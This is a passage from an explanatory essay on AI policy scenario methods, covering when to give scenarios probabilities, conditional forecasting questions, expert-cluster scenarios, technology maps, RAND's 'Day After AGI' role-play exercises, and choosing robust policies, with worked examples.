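Some scenario writers would rather let users judge how likely each scenario is. That can work for a small group of well-informed officials who can question the writers. With a large and varied audience, the writers often know more than their readers, so withholding their judgments deprives readers of useful information. *Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a set of scenarios mainly projects one number, such as annual emissions, and weakest for stories with many qualitative features.

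By that standard, the OECD's four AI scenarios are good candidates for probabilities because they differ mainly in the speed of progress and have a wide audience. The OECD team could have estimated the probability that by mid-2030 AI will complete software tasks that take people less than a day, between a day and a week, or longer. CFG's five scenarios are poor candidates because they combine nine parameters and have two endings each.

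### Where AI scenario writers stand

Neither team gave probabilities to its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* presents its scenarios as plausible, diverse starting points for testing policies. But the Centre doesn't object to numbers in general, since it also wants governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes many probabilities but mostly keeps them out of its stories, putting them in footnotes and supplements instead. A story has to follow one path, and the group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* notes that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalizes AGI "with 38% probability."

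Readers don't always find probabilities that are published apart from the scenario, as the confusion over the year in the title of *AI 2027* showed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested putting an up-to-date forecast on the front page. Publishing probabilities isn't enough to stop readers from inventing their own if the story is much easier to find.

The team did estimate the probability of its recommended future, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarize an interview with Kokotajlo, the team thinks the plan, or something like it, has a 5% to 20% chance of happening. That range is useful to anyone deciding whether to campaign for the plan or prepare for its failure.

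### Turning a branch into a question

Writers can also ask forecasters about a single point where the story could go either way, without giving the whole story a probability. In CFG's Plateau scenario, for example, a company releases the weights of a powerful model and a wave of automated hacking follows. Forecasters could estimate how likely such a release would be to lead to that hacking.

The team would first rewrite the release as a question that someone can settle, such as whether, by the end of 2027, any developer will publish the weights of a model that scores within five points of the best model on a named test. It would do the same for the hacking, perhaps by asking whether AI-run attacks will cause at least $10 billion of damage by the end of 2028. Forecasters would then estimate the probability of the release, the probability of that much damage if the release happens, and the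 probability of that much damage if it doesn't.

Suppose the answers are 30%, 40% and 15%. The overall chance of the attacks is then

$$0.30\times0.40+0.70\times0.15=22.5\%$$

If the same forecasters say 35% when asked about the attacks directly, their answers are inconsistent, and the team can ask which answer they want to change.

The gap between 40% and 15% makes the release a good signpost, but a ban on releases wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by 25 percentage points. Releases may be more likely when AI is improving quickly, and quick improvement would help hackers even if every company kept its weights secret. Questions about laws have the same problem. Governments tend to pass strict laws when they are already alarmed, so a forecaster could reasonably expect *more* attacks with a strict law than without one.

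A better question would hold the danger constant. The team could ask forecasters to imagine a parliament evenly divided over a ban, and to give the chance of attacks if the ban passes by one vote and if it fails by one vote. The two worlds would be almost identical apart from the law, so the difference between the answers would be a fair estimate of the ban's effect.

Sarma and colleagues want more conditional questions because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given action would change that chance. But forecasters can't be scored on all their answers to conditional questions. If a company releases the weights, nobody will ever learn how many attacks would have happened if it hadn't. A team therefore needs to ask many of these questions to find out whether its forecasters are good at answering them.

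### From expert answers to stories

Researchers can also collect forecasts first and build scenarios from them. In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control*, Kilian and colleagues (2023) began with 14 features of the future, such as which region leads in AI and how much companies coordinate on safety. Convergence Analysis reports that these features had 47 possible values in total, giving more than 15 million combinations. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each feature, then used a computer-aided form of morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. They named the scenarios "balancing act," "accelerating change," "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence," and wrote a story for each.

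Clusters are more informative than separate averages because they show which expectations experts hold together. Suppose five experts expect fast progress led by governments and five expect slow progress led by companies. Looking at each feature separately shows an even split on speed and on who leads, which makes fast progress led by companies look as likely as any other combination, although none of the ten experts expects it.

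Convergence Analysis warns, however, that scenarios based on expert opinion have predictive value only if expert forecasts do. If nearly every expert overlooks a possibility, it won't form a cluster, even though contrasting scenarios are supposed to catch such oversights. A team could guard against this by adding one scenario that no cluster supports.

### From near technologies to distant ones

Ross Gruetzemacher proposed a more ambitious combination, called judgmental distillation mapping, in 2019. It produces a map of future technologies, in which arrows lead from each technology to the ones it would make possible, along with a range of dates for each. The process has five steps:

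1. The organizers collect historical data, existing forecasts and scenarios.
2. They interview experts about this material and ask how the technologies depend on one another.
3. They distill the answers into a map, usually with between 6 and 20 technologies.
4. Forecasters estimate dates for the nearest technologies, using Delphi panels, prediction markets or superforecasters.
5. A computer works out dates for the more distant technologies, which those methods can't forecast well.

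The last step uses repeated random draws. Suppose an AI researcher that needs no human help requires two capabilities, learning on the job and working reliably for months. The computer draws a date for each from the forecasters' distributions, takes the later date, and adds the time needed to combine the capabilities. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution of dates for when the AI researcher will arrive.

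The arrows on the map can affect the result as much as the dates do. If both technologies depend on the same increase in computing power, they will tend to arrive together, so the chance of having both by a given year is higher than if they were independent.

The map leaves out politics and economics, so planners use it as the technical background for three or four ordinary scenarios. The organizers also use it to choose questions for the next round, perhaps a year later. The method needs many experts and a skilled team, whose own judgment influences every step. Gruetzemacher illustrated it with randomly chosen dates, so the example shows what a finished map would look like but not how accurate it would be.

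Convergence Analysis describes a related project, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, which maps how 26 factors affect the chance of an existential catastrophe. Analysts can use such a map to represent a policy as a change to one factor and follow its effects. But Convergence Analysis calls it fragile because a diagram of causes and effects is unlikely to capture something so complex and unprecedented.

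### The day after AGI

Role-play exercises combine a scenario with the judgment of their participants. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants act as senior US officials facing a crisis that is also a step toward a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, imaginary staffs present the options, and the group recommends a course of action to the President.

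*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one exercise. The exercise opened with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party was starting a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company said it had crossed a performance threshold amounting to AGI and asked for direct government support.

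The advice depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Someone who takes AGI to mean software that can do most office work may expect years of gradual adoption, while someone who takes it to mean a system that can rapidly improve itself may expect to have only weeks. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China.

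Rich Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness, not prediction. For that purpose, it's useful to discover in a game rather than in a real crisis that officials will disagree about what the company has built. If the exercise were a poll about the best policy, its sensitivity to definitions would be a serious flaw, because changing the definition could reverse the result. The organizers could learn more by fixing the definition and the time available in advance, then changing only one of them between runs. If the advice changed with the definition regardless of who was playing, officials would know to settle the definition first.

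Participants facing very different crises made some of the same requests. Those in Two Moonshots wanted the government to understand advanced AI better, both at home and abroad. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that participants' priorities included rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises with 119 participants and list monitoring of proliferation and early warning of biological threats among the proposed capabilities.

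Faster, better information seems worth funding no matter which of these crises is most likely. But RAND designed all three exercises, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Also, people who have just struggled through a crisis with too little information will naturally ask for more.

### Writing the story in which the policy works

In scenario scrutiny, someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible story in which it succeeds. This uses the logic of a thought experiment. The writer assumes that a government adopts the policy and asks what would follow, much as Good assumed an ultraintelligent machine. The exercise can reveal that two beliefs conflict, as Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies did.

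The AI Futures Project found such a conflict in its own plan. It wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. Partway through the story, the writers realized that a robust agreement would need technology for checking that both sides were complying, much of which didn't exist yet. They went back and added a crash program to develop it, and changed which policies they would recommend now.

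A scenario writer keeps asking what happens next. Suppose someone proposes that the US should beat China to AGI. If the US wins by a year and China responds with an emergency program of its own, the US has to decide how to use its lead. It could, for example, sabotage the Chinese program, share the technology or simply benefit from the economic growth. The proposal is incomplete until its supporters say what the US should do with the lead.

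The other question is whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. An agreement between rivals often fails this test because both would gain by cheating. One commenter objected that governments don't always follow their countries' interests, citing President Trump's tariffs. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan that needs a major actor to behave against its incentives isn't hopeless, but the plan's supporters should explain why the actor would do so. Another commenter noted that such stories often assume that someone has the authority to order and enforce a pause.

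How useful a policy seems can depend on which scenario the writer starts from. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause does little in *AI 2027*, where the leading company must choose between using a system it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China. In a scenario where criminals misuse AI, the same law might make companies much more careful. To decide how useful the law would be, officials have to judge how likely each scenario is. The AI Futures Project recommends asking how much the writer had to change the most likely scenario to make the policy matter.

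A coherent story in which a policy succeeds meets only a minimum standard, because one such story doesn't show that success is likely. The AI Futures Project therefore advises choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

### One choice, three futures

Nakicenovic, who had argued against guessing the most likely outcome, later helped work out how a government could choose such policies. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) contrast two procedures. In "predict-then-act," experts estimate probabilities, and analysts use them to rank policies by their average results. In the alternative, analysts first look for a policy that does fairly well in many scenarios, then ask how likely the scenarios where it does badly would have to be for another policy to be better. Lempert and colleagues recommend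 the second procedure when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, what the odds are, or what counts as a good result.

Suppose a government is choosing rules for companies that train advanced AI. It can keep the rules light, require a license now for every large training run, or pass a staged law whose strict parts take effect only if AI crosses a stated threshold. Officials score each policy from 0 (disastrous) to 100 (excellent) in three scenarios. The scores here are invented.

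| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Staged law | 70 | 65 | 40 |
| Licenses now | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Without probabilities, cautious officials might compare each policy's worst score, which is 0 for light rules, 40 for the staged law and 30 for licenses, and choose the staged law. They would also choose it if they wanted to limit regret, meaning the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same scenario. Light rules fall 80 points short if progress accelerates and licenses fall 60 short if it stalls, but the staged law is never more than 40 points short.

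Probabilities can change the choice. Suppose officials give stalling a 60% chance, continued progress 30% and acceleration 10%. The average score for light rules is

$$0.6\times90+0.3\times60+0.1\times0=72$$

compared with 65.5 for the staged law and 41 for licenses, so light rules win. If the chances are 20%, 30% and 50% instead, licenses win with 61, ahead of the staged law with 53.5 and light rules with 36.

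Officials who can't agree on the probabilities can still work out at what point the best choice changes. If the chance of continued progress is fixed at 30%, the staged law has the best average result as long as the chance of acceleration is between about 21% and 41%. Two ministers who put that chance at 25% and 38% don't need to settle their disagreement, because the staged law is the best choice at either estimate. A minister who puts it at 5% should vote against the staged law, so the government does need to resolve that minister's disagreement with the other two.

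When readers make up their own odds, their choice of policy can depend on how the writers divide the stories, as the same table shows. A reader who gives the three scenarios equal chances will choose the staged law, which averages about 58. Suppose the writers then split the acceleration story into two endings with the same scores, though nothing about the world has changed. A reader who gives all four stories equal chances raises the probability of acceleration from 33% to 50% and switches to licenses, which now average 60 against about 54 for the staged law.

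The table assumes that the government's choice doesn't affect which scenario happens. That is reasonable for a small country with no leading AI company. In the US, licenses might slow progress, so each policy would need its own set of probabilities. Officials could get these by asking forecasters conditional questions.

Lempert and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach depends heavily on the analysts, who choose the policies and scenarios to compare. The staged law looks safe partly because the table has no scenario in which a company crosses the threshold and hides it. In that scenario the strict rules would never take effect, and the law might do no better than light rules. Lempert and colleagues think predict-then-act is probably more useful where scientists can estimate the odds well, or where there are few ways to hedge.

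### Can a government plan without odds?

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios and not to plan around a single estimate. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, while the 50% date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. Planners who follow this advice would write at least one scenario in which AGI arrives almost at once and another in which it takes decades, instead of averaging the dates. They would then concentrate on the scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences, and for which adequate plans are lacking.

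Governments already plan this way for an attack on Taiwan or another attack like 9/11. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. They warn against planning only for the future that seems comfortable and probable, and they favor plans that officials can adapt. The transportation experts similarly moved toward flexible investments after working with scenarios.

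The main objection to leaving out probabilities is that budgets are limited. A government can afford to write a plan for every serious contingency, but not to buy equipment and train staff for all of them. Convergence Analysis similarly argues that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work only in some, so someone has to decide which scenarios are more likely. Dividing the budget equally doesn't avoid that decision, because it implies that a remote danger deserves as much money as a pressing one.

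Suppose an AI-run attack on the power grid would cause $10 billion of damage, and a $50 million program would halve it. If the attack has a 10% chance of happening, the program saves $500 million on average and is an excellent investment. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves only $5 million, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues make a rough judgment about likelihood when they call a scenario plausible, but "plausible" could describe both of these cases.

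Officials don't need an exact probability here either. The program breaks even at 1%, so they only need to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that. Even this can be difficult when the danger has no precedent. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%, and the AI experts put it above 1%. If a program against that danger also broke even at 1%, the two groups would give opposite advice.
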